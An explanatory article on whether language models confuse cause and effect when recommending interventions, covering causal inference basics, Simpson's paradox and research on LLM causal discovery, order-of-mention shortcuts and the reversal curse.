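# Do language models confuse causal direction when recommending interventions?

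## Cause, effect and the choice of what to change

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that predict how a piece of text continues. Many people ask chatbots what to change to get a better result, such as which habit to drop to sleep longer or which setting to alter to stop a server from crashing. Good advice depends on causal direction, meaning which of two related things causes the other, because changing the cause changes the effect but not the other way round. Advice that gets the direction wrong can still sound sensible because the two things do occur together.

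Experiments can test whether language models make this mistake and, if so, at what point in their reasoning. These experiments use concepts from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions.

### Seeing a value and setting it

In a town of 1,000 people, 20% are ill. Of the ill, 90% see a doctor; of the healthy, 10% do. That makes 180 ill visitors and 80 healthy ones, so 69% of the people who visit the clinic are ill. Among the 740 who stay at home, only 20 are ill, or 2.7%. Someone who had only these two percentages might conclude that the clinic is a menace and recommend closing it. Closing it would leave illness at 20%, since the same 200 people would be ill at home. (The example ignores any good the doctor does. Counting it would make the recommendation worse.)

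Let X stand for visiting the doctor and Y for being ill. The expression P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to have a certain value, and here P(ill | no visit) is 2.7%. The expression P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y after an intervention, in which someone sets X from outside, and P(ill | do(no visit)) is 20%. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) bases its account of causation on this difference, and its chapter *The Effects of Interventions* explains the difference in terms of what changes. Here, closing the clinic changes the town, while picking out the people who stayed at home changes only what an observer expects of them.

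Both numbers are correct. A nurse guessing whether the next visitor is ill should use the 69%, but even an excellent predictor can be useless to change. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of yellow fingertips, which may help a dentist predict gum disease because smokers have them. Giving up smoking may lower the risk of gum disease, but scrubbing the fingers would not.

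People who have had CT scans later show higher rates of cancer, and the radiation is one possible reason. But *Mendelian randomisation*, a review of research on bowel cancer, points out that it is hard to rule out reverse causation, in which early symptoms of the cancer led some of these people to have a scan.

### Three causal stories for the same data

So far the example has assumed that illness causes visits, which we know from common sense, not from the counts. Each story in the table below produces the same counts: 180 ill visitors, 80 healthy visitors, 20 ill people at home and 720 healthy people at home.

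| Causal story | How it produces the counts | Illness after closing the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Illness causes visits | 200 people fall ill; 90% of them and 10% of the others go to the clinic | 20% |
| Visits cause illness | 260 people go for a check-up and 180 catch an infection in the waiting room; 20 of the other 740 catch it elsewhere | 2.7% |
| A common cause produces both | 250 people live beside a chemical leak; 80% of them fall ill, and 90% of them, ill or not, go for a test; of the other 750 nobody falls ill and 35 visit | 20% |

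Closing the clinic is excellent advice in the waiting-room story, but it does nothing in the chemical-leak story, where repairing the leak would bring illness down to zero. An analyst with data on a million such towns could not tell from that data alone which story was true.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this into a principle. As *Empirical methods that provide physical descriptions of dynamic cellular processes* states it, if X and Y are statistically dependent, then X causes Y, Y causes X, or a third variable, called a confounder, causes both. Bashir and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people with more bookshelves have less gum disease, year after year and in large samples. Income and education affect both how many bookshelves people have and how healthy their gums are, so giving people bookshelves would not prevent gum disease.

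Selecting which cases to study can also create a correlation. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and looking only at cases with a certain value of the collider makes its causes correlate, even when they are unrelated. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* illustrates this with an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose ear infections and throat infections each affect 10% of people, independently, and only people with at least one of them attend the clinic. Every patient without an ear infection then has a throat infection, but only 10% of patients with an ear infection do, so ear infections seem to protect against throat infections if we look only at the clinic's records.

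### Causal graphs and Pearl's three levels

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. The three stories above correspond to three graphs: illness → visit, visit → illness, and illness ← leak → visit. Attendance at the ear, nose and throat clinic is a collider because two arrows point to it (ear infection → attendance ← throat infection).

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. As Pearl and colleagues define it, the model has background variables, whose causes lie outside it, and variables to explain, each with a function that sets its value from the other variables. One variable is a direct cause of another if it appears in the other's function. In one such model of the town, every person has a random number U between 0 and 100. Ill people visit the doctor if their U is below 90, and healthy people if theirs is below 10.

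We can then calculate the effect of closing the clinic by replacing the rule for visits with "nobody visits", which deletes every arrow into that variable, and leaving the other equations unchanged. The rule for illness doesn't include visits, so illness stays at 20%. In the waiting-room model it does, so the same change lowers illness to 2.7%.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, sorts questions into three levels. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, lists them with their symbols:

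- Association, P(y | x), concerns what seeing one thing tells an observer about another. What does a symptom reveal about a disease?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x), z), concerns what will follow from an action, possibly among cases with some further feature z. Will aspirin cure my headache?
- Counterfactuals, P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), concern what would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

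The levels form a hierarchy, in which answering a question takes information from its own level or a higher one. The town example showed that information about association is not enough to answer questions about intervention. Information about intervention is also not enough to answer counterfactual questions, though this gap is subtler. Suppose an ill woman went to the doctor, and we want to know whether she would have gone had she been healthy. Under the rule above, her U must be below 90, and one ninth of that range is below 10, so the probability that she would have gone is about 11%. If healthy people instead went when their U was 90 or more, 10% of them would still go and every survey and experiment would give the same results, but this woman would not have gone. Repeating the experiment would not help, because nobody can rerun her week without the illness.

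Advice about what to change belongs to the level of intervention, and explaining a past failure ("would the server have crashed without last night's update?") belongs to the counterfactual level. Pearl argued in 2018 that machine learning was stuck at the level of association as long as it only optimised some property of observed data. That argument does not settle whether language models are limited to association. They learn from text full of other people's causal knowledge, including reports of experiments, so they may pick up causal information that no table of counts contains.

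### Simpson's paradox and the adjustment formula

Advice that correctly identifies which variable is the cause can still be bad, because it can be wrong about whether the cause raises or lowers the effect. For example, suppose that half of 1,000 patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill, and that doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated, recovered | Untreated, recovered |
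|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All patients | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

Treated patients do better than untreated patients by ten points among severe cases and by ten points among mild cases, but worse by twenty points in the whole group. This is Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who discussed such cases in 1951. The arithmetic is correct. The reversal occurs because most treated patients are severe cases and most untreated patients are mild ones, so the whole-group comparison is largely between severe and mild illness.

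Severity here is a confounder: it influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers. The right comparison is between a world in which everyone gets the treatment and a world in which nobody does. The adjustment formula computes both from the existing records:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z)

The adjusted recovery rate is the average of the rates at each level of severity z, weighted by how common that level is among all patients. It is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 65% with treatment and 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 55% without it. The treatment raises recovery by ten percentage points, so advising against it because of the bottom row would harm patients.

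The derivation in *The Effects of Interventions* rests on what stays the same when someone sets x. Treating everyone does not change how many patients arrive severely ill or how a patient of given severity responds, so P(z) and P(y | x, z) keep their values. The intervention only removes the arrow from severity to treatment. The raw rates differ from the adjusted ones only in how they weight the severity groups. Among the treated, 80% are severe, so the raw rate is 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 50%. A randomised trial makes the formula unnecessary because it assigns treatment by coin toss, regardless of severity.

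Splitting the data into subgroups can mislead when the treatment affects the variable that defines them. If the numbers in the table stayed the same, but treatment had been assigned at random and staff had recorded severity a week later, severity would be an effect of the treatment. The drug would leave 80% of those who took it severely ill, compared with 20% of those who did not, and the bottom row would correctly show that it lowers recovery from 70% to 50%. Adjusting for severity would hide most of this harm and make the drug look beneficial. Pearl and colleagues give a similar example, using the same records of 700 patients in two versions. The separate rows give the correct advice when they stand for men and women, but the total gives it when the rows stand for blood pressure at the end of the study.

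The back-door criterion is a general test for which variables to adjust for. A set of variables passes for the effect of X on Y if it contains no variable that X affects and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Adjusting for a confounder blocks the path through it, whereas adjusting for a collider opens a path that was already blocked. If a confounder was not measured, analysts cannot adjust for it, and the data may not determine the effect.

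People find all this hard. The philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues asked university students whether a difference that holds in each of two subgroups must also hold in the total. Only 12% correctly answered that it need not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). Researchers disagree about why people go wrong. Pearl argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013) that people read the percentages causally, and that their intuition is then sound because an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided that the action does not change the sizes of the subgroups. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reply that people are still surprised when the example is red and blue marbles in two bags, which involves no causation, and they attribute the surprise to a mistake about ratios. On either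 account, the people who wrote the text that language models learn from are prone to such errors.

### Three errors and what they do to advice

The examples contain three distinct mistakes. They call for different remedies, and a test that detects one may miss the others.

A reversed arrow is the error of treating an effect as the cause and its cause as the effect. Advice based on this error leaves the problem in place and removes any benefit the effect provided, as with the closed clinic. Pearl and colleagues set their students an absurd version, in which the advice is to dismiss some firefighters because towns with more fires have more of them. Real cases are less obvious. For example, moderate drinkers often appear healthier than people who do not drink. *Using allele scores to identify confounding by reverse causation*, a study of the UK Biobank health database, found signs that much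 of this apparent benefit reflects the effect of health on drinking. This fits the "sick quitter" hypothesis that people give up alcohol because their health is failing.

When someone overlooks a confounder, the recommended change may have no effect, or a much smaller one than the correlation suggests. The remedy is to look for the third variable, since swapping cause and effect would not help. Hormone replacement therapy appeared in observational studies to protect women against coronary heart disease, but randomised trials showed no such protection. *Usefulness of Mendelian Randomization in Observational Epidemiology* cites this as one of several protective factors that large trials failed to confirm, and lists confounding, reverse causation and biased selection as the usual explanations. It is often unclear at first which of these applies. After a Canadian study found that teenagers who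 text heavily are more "shallow", some journalists concluded that texting makes them so. *The Effects of Interventions* notes that shallow teenagers may instead be more drawn to texting, or that something else may cause both.

Sign reversal is mistaking a harmful change for a helpful one, or the reverse. It is the most dangerous of the three errors because following the advice makes matters worse. A missed confounder can produce it, as in the table of treated patients, and so can a reversed arrow between treatment and severity. It can also occur without either mistake, as when someone knows that a drug affects blood pressure but misremembers whether the drug raises or lowers it.

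In a well-known machine learning case, researchers wanted a program to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying, so that hospitals could treat those patients without admitting them. The program learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that this was true in the records because asthmatics with pneumonia got fast, aggressive treatment. The rule was accurate for patients who receive the usual care, but using it to send asthmatics home would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

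### How language models learn, and how researchers examine them

The first and largest stage of building a language model is pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous collection of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability. The procedure minimises the sum of −log P(w<sub>t</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>t−1</sub>) over all positions t in the text. This fits a conditional probability, which is on Pearl's level of association, though the associations are between words. The formula rewards getting causes right only in so far as this helps to predict what people write.

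Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, often with people or other programs scoring its answers. Researchers also use it to teach a particular skill. The survey *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (Ma, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on artificial data with known causes. The model's accuracy at choosing which of two variables causes the other rose from 75% to 90%.

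A prompt is text that the model continues, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model can use anything in the prompt, such as a table of data or a few solved examples, but the effect ends with the conversation. Users can also ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Ma reports that adding a phrase such as "you are a helpful causal assistant" can noticeably raise scores on causal tasks, and that answers can become inconsistent from one prompt to another. Scores therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

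The word "intervention" also has a different meaning when researchers question a model in plain language. In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) use it for an action added to a described situation, whose effects the model has to predict. This doesn't involve manipulating a real system or computing P(y | do(x)). A model might answer correctly by working through the causes, or because its training data contained many similar stories. Zhao and colleagues also find that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for this kind of prediction are scarce compared with those for identifying causal relations already present in a text.

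Researchers can study a model's activations as well as its answers. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces while the model processes a sentence, and a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on them. To find out whether a model represents causal direction, a researcher might collect activations for thousands of sentences, half of which name the cause first, and then search for weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for the activations h of the cause-first sentences and negative for the rest. If the rule also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about direction. But a successful probe shows only a correlation between activations and a property of the text, so the model may not use this information when it gives advice. To show that the information affects the answers, the researcher has to alter the activations and see whether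 the answers change.

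## How models learn from text which thing causes which

In the simplest test of causal direction, researchers give a model two variable names, such as altitude and temperature, and ask which one causes the other. The model gets no measurements, so it can use only what it learned about those words in training. Statistical programs for the same task use the measurements instead of the names.

### Choosing the cause from two names

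In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) tested models on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which are pairs of real-world variables whose causal direction is already known. According to *CausalEval*, a review of such tests by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), GPT-3.5-turbo picked the right direction in 81% to 89% of the pairs and its successor GPT-4 in 96%, where guessing would give 50%. Ma reports that these models also did better than the leading statistical methods on the Tübingen pairs and on a dataset about nerve pain.

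Those figures are now outdated, and they were high even for their time. In another pairwise test that Ma tabulates, GPT-3.5 scored 58%, GPT-4 76% and GPT-4-Turbo 82%. Some of the gap may come from the choice of pairs, since some relationships, such as the one between altitude and temperature, are common knowledge.

The Tübingen collection was on the web before companies trained these models, so the models might have memorised it. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* tested for this, according to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023). The researchers gave each model a row's number and variable names and asked it to fill in the remaining columns. GPT-3.5 recalled 58% of the missing cells and 19% of whole rows without error, and GPT-4 recalled 61% and 25%. The survey concludes that the models had probably seen the dataset, but that memory of it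 does not account for their accuracy.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the check can detect whether a model has memorized the table, but a model that never saw the table could still have read in many other texts that air gets colder with height.

### The "causal parrots" debate

Observational data alone cannot settle causal direction, as the town example showed, yet language models often answer causal questions correctly. The objection in *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) is that these correct answers come from training text that already contains other people's causal conclusions. A scientist can infer that altitude affects temperature by taking measurements on many mountains, or can read it in an encyclopedia, which is closer to how language models learn it.

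The paper makes this precise with an example about chocolate. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head (a 2012 study found a correlation of 0.791), presumably because wealth raises both. In a simplified version, three coin tosses per country determine wealth, chocolate consumption and the number of laureates. A country eats a lot of chocolate if the wealth and chocolate coins both land heads, and it has many laureates if the wealth and science coins both land heads. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of the chocolate-eating countries do, because those countries are all wealthy. If every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate, the share with many laureates would stay at a quarter.

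Whether eating more chocolate would produce more Nobel laureates can be worked out from a text that states the causal graph, with arrows from wealth to both, but not from a table of chocolate consumption and laureates. Zečević and colleagues call the process that produces such text a meta structural causal model. They define one model as "meta" to another if ordinary observations of the first can answer questions about interventions in the second.

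Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the causal fact and repeating that fact was the best way to predict the text. To prove this, researchers would have to identify the process that put the facts into the training text, show that the facts are the best answers by the measure used in training, and show that models give those answers. Zečević and colleagues regard the first two steps as close to impossible and tested only the third.

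Some of their questions described a chain of causes and asked whether an early link causes a later one ("If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?"). On 20 such questions, GPT-3 scored 45%, Meta's OPT scored 20%, and Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, scored 50%. After reading a few worked examples, GPT-3 answered all 20 correctly. OPT rose to 80%, but mainly by giving almost every question the same answer. Answering "yes" every time would score 75%. GPT-4 answered every question correctly without examples, though an earlier version of the questions was online before it was trained.

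These results show that models of that period reasoned poorly about causal chains, which is separate from whether they repeat stated facts. A more informative result is that GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions that used invented words (Quab, Blaong and Wahrg), since it cannot have memorised facts about things that do not exist. It may still have learned from text the general rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.

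Several later studies looked for memory more directly, and they disagree:

- *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) gave models only the list of variables from well-known causal graphs. The models rebuilt the arrows with very high accuracy, which suggests that they had memorised the graphs. A model with good general knowledge could draw many of the same arrows, however.
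- *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared material from the Pile, a public collection of training text, with material from outside it. Models did no better on the causal relations they had already seen. The paper adds that a model may need to see something more than 100 times to memorise it reliably, so this result does not rule out recall of common facts.
- *DMCD* (2026) examined a method that combines a language model with statistical tests. The researchers replaced the variable names with neutral labels, reworded the descriptions and removed the names of the datasets. They found no evidence that the method depended on memorised graphs.

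A recalled fact is as useful for advice as a derived one if it is true and fits the case. *Causal Parrots* accepts this, since it counts a model as causal for a given question if the model gives the right answer about the intervention, wherever the answer came from. Relying on recall is risky when nobody has written about the question, or when the model has learned false statements along with true ones.

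### Models that draw too many arrows

Real problems usually involve more than two variables. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, extended the pairwise test to whole causal graphs. They tested 12 open-weight models on six published graphs, ranging from 7 variables about lung disease to 186 about electrical tests of muscles. For every pair of variables, they asked separately whether A causes B and whether B causes A. Five prompt styles brought the total to about 2.5 million questions.

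The models answered "yes" far too often. On the largest graph, they found almost half of the true arrows, but fewer than 2% of the arrows they drew were correct. The table groups the wrong "yes" answers by how A and B are related in the published graph, which has no arrow from A to B in any of these cases.

| What the published graph contains | Questions | Answered "yes" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
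| An arrow from B to A, so that "yes" reverses it | 29,559 | 10,644 | 36.0% |
| An indirect path from A to B through other variables | 161,520 | 64,568 | 40.0% |
| Neither of these | 2,256,303 | 637,205 | 28.2% |

Reversed arrows make up only 1.5% of the 712,417 wrong arrows, mostly because the models had far fewer chances to reverse an arrow than to add one between unlinked things. Each true arrow has only one reverse, while the largest graph has about 125 pairs without an arrow for every pair with one. When a question gave the models a chance to reverse an arrow, they did so 36% of the time. The 36% matters more than the 1.5% for a person who asks a chatbot about two things that are related but has the direction backwards.

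The models answered "yes" for about 51% of the arrows that do exist, a rate implied by the paper's figures for each graph, compared with 36% of reversed arrows and 28% of pairs with neither an arrow nor an indirect path from A to B. They do pick up direction, but only weakly.

When Kumar and colleagues asked the models for a confidence score with each answer, 84.6% of the reversed causal arrows came with a score of 80 or more out of 100, so the scores would not have exposed most of these errors. Comparing answers across five prompt styles worked better. For the larger models, keeping only the arrows that at least four styles supported removed 44.7% of the arrows and raised the share of correct ones from 25.0% to 33.1%.

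The study makes the models look worse than they are in two ways. The prompts ask "Does A cause B?" and most of them mention direct causation only when requesting a confidence score, so "yes" is a fair answer when A causes B through an intermediate step. The published graphs also reflect their designers' choices about what to include, and some of the arrows the models added may be real. Neither point excuses the reversals, because in those cases the graph contains an arrow and the model gave the opposite direction.

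Larger models did better on some graphs. On the lung disease graph, the average F1 score, which combines the share of the model's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it found, rose from 0.48 for models with 4 to 14 billion weights to 0.68 for those with 31 to 72 billion. On the muscle graph, it was 0.03 for both groups. Memorization may explain part of the improvement. The lung disease graph is a textbook example from 1988, and one of the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B, could reproduce it with a single mistake when given a reference to its source and a general description. The same check did not flag any model for memorization on the other five graphs.

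### Reading causes out of real texts

People often give a chatbot a document and ask about its contents, which is easier in one respect because the text may state the causes. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on passages from 12 datasets, including medical abstracts and financial news. A model first had to decide whether a passage states a causal link, as "Smoking damages the lungs" does and "The cause of the rash is unknown" does not. It then had to copy out the phrases for the cause and the effect.

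The best model at the first task, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, averaged 49.57%, and the best at the second, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, averaged 47.12%. Anuyah and colleagues conclude that such models are not yet reliable enough for medicine. These scores are weak evidence about whether models confuse causal direction, because an extraction fails whether the model swaps cause and effect, misses one of several pairs or copies the wrong words. Some scores are also too low to reflect causal knowledge alone. Three of the models scored below 5% on the first task, a yes-or-no question on which random guessing would probably do much better, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored only 2.46% on the second. Trouble with the required answer format may partly explain these low scores.

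Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, counted reversed arrows separately. They collected 292 academic papers on subjects from environmental science to business, each built around one diagram of causes and effects. They removed the diagram and any explicit references to it, then gave a model the remaining text and the number of variables and asked it to reconstruct the diagram. The papers average about 40,000 characters and the diagrams 25 variables. Another language model, DeepSeek v3.2, compared each result with the original diagram.

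The ten models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, both from late 2025. Opus had the highest average F1 score, 0.535. Giving the models the correct list of variables raised the best score only to 0.551, so most of the difficulty was in identifying the causal arrows between variables. Scores fell by around half on the papers that left the most variables unmentioned.

Almost none of these errors were reversals. Of the arrows Opus drew, 33.2% matched the diagram, meaning they linked two variables that the diagram also links, and only 0.9% of all its arrows ran the wrong way. As a share of matched arrows, reversals range from 2.2% for GPT 5.2 to 4.5% for the older Qwen 2.5 32B. These rates are low, and much lower than the 36% that Kumar and colleagues measured. Saklad and colleagues write that reversals are below 1.1% of matched arrows, but their table gives that figure as a share of all the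 arrows a model drew.

Differences between the two tests could explain this gap. In this test, the models were given a text that discussed the relationships, and they chose which arrows to draw. Kumar and colleagues used smaller models, gave them no such text, and made them judge every backward arrow.

A paper in the collection on farming in China's Qinba Mountains illustrates the usual kind of failure. Its diagram has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and farmland area to grain output. DeepSeek R1 mentioned rainfall in its reasoning but left both rainfall and sunshine out of its graph, and it connected farmland to cash crops instead of grain. It therefore missed all three arrows, though it didn't reverse any. An adviser using this graph would miss useful ways to raise the harvest, but would not recommend changing grain output to affect any of the three causes.

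Many of the arrows that did not match the diagram were still reasonable. The text gave some support to 88.2% of the arrows Opus drew, and arrows supported only by the text still earned credit. Opus therefore scored 0.853 out of 1 for the validity of its arrows, but only 0.305 for recovering the arrows in the diagram. Memory of the papers does not seem to have mattered much. Saklad and colleagues compared three models' results on papers from before and after the models were trained and found no significant difference, although only 35 papers in the collection dated from 2024 or later.

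### Teaching a model about events that never happened

None of these tests controls what the model read in training. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by using invented facts. It tests whether a model can learn which thing causes which from text that never states it.

They first generated a random causal graph of 100 fictional events, called event1 to event100. From the graph they derived which events happen before others, which happen in the same place, and what would have happened if a given event had not. They then used fixed templates to turn these facts into sentences like "event40 happened before event28" and "the location of event96 is not identical to that of event4". In the main experiments, they included no sentences stating that one event causes another. Each dataset had 40,000 short scenarios, and they used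 36,000 of them to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

To test the result, they took pairs of events in which X causes Y in the hidden graph and compared three rival claims: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither causes the other. Each claim has several wordings, such as "X can cause Y" and "X can lead to Y", and every wording ends with an event. The score of a claim is the average probability that the model gives to the right final event after reading the rest of the sentence:

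score(claim) = (1/n) Σ<sub>t</sub> P(final event | rest of sentence t)

Here t runs over the n wordings. The claim with the highest score counts as the model's answer, so guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Scoring only the final event avoids penalizing long sentences for their length.

The first experiment varied the order in which the training sentences mention the two events, but kept the facts the same. One copy of the model was trained only on sentences with the earlier event first ("X preceded Y"), and another only on sentences with it second ("Y followed X").

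| Order in training | Chose "X causes Y" when the test named X first | Chose it when the test named Y first |
|---|---|---|
| X first ("X preceded Y") | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Y first ("Y followed X") | 0% | 100% |

The model's answer depended almost entirely on whether the test kept the order of the training sentences. After training on statements that X preceded Y, it preferred "X causes Y" to "Y causes X", but it also preferred "X is caused by Y" to "Y is caused by X". These answers contradict each other and share only the placement of X first. The same thing happened with non-causal sentences, such as "X is related to Y". This resembles the reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one order fails to retrieve it in the other.

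The 92.59% therefore does not show good causal reasoning. Even a perfect reasoner could not have reached it through valid inference, because knowing that one event came before another does not establish that it caused the other. The larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion weights, also followed the order of mention.

How much the shortcut of treating the first-mentioned event as the cause matters outside the laboratory depends on how consistently real text puts causes first. Joshi and colleagues took 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, and searched the Pile for places where both words occur close together. The cause came first in 60.77% of them, which favors the shortcut somewhat but leaves many counterexamples. In the experiment, reversing the order of events in 10% of the sentences weakened the shortcut considerably. Ordinary text is therefore closer to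 the mixed-order condition than to the fixed-order condition, which produced the most striking numbers. The shortcut was also stronger for pairs that appeared more often in training, so it could persist for facts that people nearly always state in the same order.

### Taking "before" for "causes"

Joshi and colleagues then randomly mixed the two orders in the training sentences, so that position no longer gave any information, and tested what the 7-billion-weight model could infer from the meaning.

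| What the training sentences stated | Conclusion that follows | Model reached it | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y does not cause X | 76.85% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither causes the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X causes Y | 28.70% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would still have happened | X does not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

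The model had some success at ruling causes out but none with counterfactual sentences, which are the only ones here that establish a cause. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did better than chance on the last row but not on the third, so they also failed to learn that X causes Y from text saying that Y would not have happened without X. The rule about places is a simplification, because a cause can act at a distance through intermediate steps.

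The wording may be partly to blame. In one training example, event58 did not occur, event84 "has no other causes", and the question is whether event84 would happen anyway. The answer is yes. That answer is meant to convey that event58 does not cause event84, but the phrase "no other causes" suggests that it does, which would confuse many people too.

The sentences about time led the models to a different mistake, the post hoc fallacy: they inferred from "X happened before Y" that X causes Y. All three sizes of Llama 2 did this more often than chance, and the larger ones did it more. Given only two options, the smallest model chose "X causes Y" over "X does not cause Y" in 71.29% of cases. These answers were true, because the hidden graph contained those arrows, but nothing in the training sentences justified them.

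This fallacy leads to different bad advice than the order-of-mention shortcut does. A model that treats the first-mentioned event as the cause will reverse cause and effect whenever a writer mentions the effect first. A model that treats the earlier event as the cause will seldom make that mistake, since effects do not precede their causes, but it will overlook confounders. For example, a barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so holding the needle still will not prevent the storm.

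More training can correct the habit. Joshi and colleagues added plain statements about some of the pairs, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8". On pairs without such a statement, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". That answer was wrong for these pairs, but the model had learned that coming first is not enough to make one event the cause of another.

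*LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* concludes more broadly that models may learn few causal facts beyond those their training text states outright. This supports the view that models parrot causal claims, but the evidence covers only one family of models from 2023 and one method of fine-tuning. The paper also cites a contrary result from 2023, in which Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained models from scratch on records of other agents' experiments. Those models learned strategies for finding causes that also worked on new causal structures.

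### Order of mention in newer models

Kumar and colleagues found a possible sign of the same shortcut in more recent models. To check whether their two separate questions had caused the extra arrows, they gave four of the models both variables at once, with three options: A causes B, B causes A, or no direct arrow. The order of the two variables was fixed for each pair. On the muscle graph, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B found none of the true arrows from the second variable to the first, even though both drew arrows readily. Llama drew one in 91.0% of the pairs that the graph leaves unconnected.

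This looks like a strong preference for the first-named variable as the cause. However, "A causes B" was also the first option listed, so the models may have favoured it for its position. Repeating the test with the options reordered would distinguish between the two explanations. The graph also had unequal numbers of true arrows in the two directions, which complicates the comparison.

In the test on academic papers, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models evidently used the meaning of the sentences in front of them. They reversed only 2% to 5% of their matched arrows. A model that relied on order of mention would have reversed far more, if the effect comes first in those papers about as often as it does in the Pile, roughly four times in ten. But reading a sentence in a prompt is easier than learning from it in training, when the model has to store the fact in its weights and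 use it later without the sentence. Joshi and colleagues found the order-of-mention shortcut in what models learned from training, so the newer models' accurate reading of prompts doesn't show that they no longer learn it.

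## A fact learned in one order and asked for in the other

Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer both "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?" A language model whose training data states the fact only in that order may be able to answer only the first question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. It matters for causal advice because people who ask for such advice usually know the effect, such as a headache, and want to know the cause.

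### Tests on invented and real celebrities

Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities so that no model could have read about them. Some training sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). Each group had 30 facts, each worded 30 ways without changing the order. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on these sentences, the researchers gave it each name and asked for the description, then gave it each description and asked for the name.

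| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because an answer had to match the expected text exactly, which is harder for a long description than for a name.

A model that fails to produce the right name from a description might still give that name a higher probability than other names. To check this, Berglund and colleagues took the people whose names came first in training, gave the model their descriptions, and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same data. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for correct names and −10.28 for random ones. The difference was not statistically significant in any of 12 runs, on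 models from 350 million to 175 billion weights. More training sentences and different training settings did not help. Adding a third group of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders did not help either, although the models might have learned from it that such sentences are reversible.

The same models easily reversed facts stated in the prompt. Given the sentence and three solved examples, the smallest GPT-3 model correctly reversed 100% of the name-first facts and 96.67% of the description-first ones. The three larger models scored 100% on both. The models could therefore infer "B is A" from "A is B", but only when "A is B" was in the prompt.

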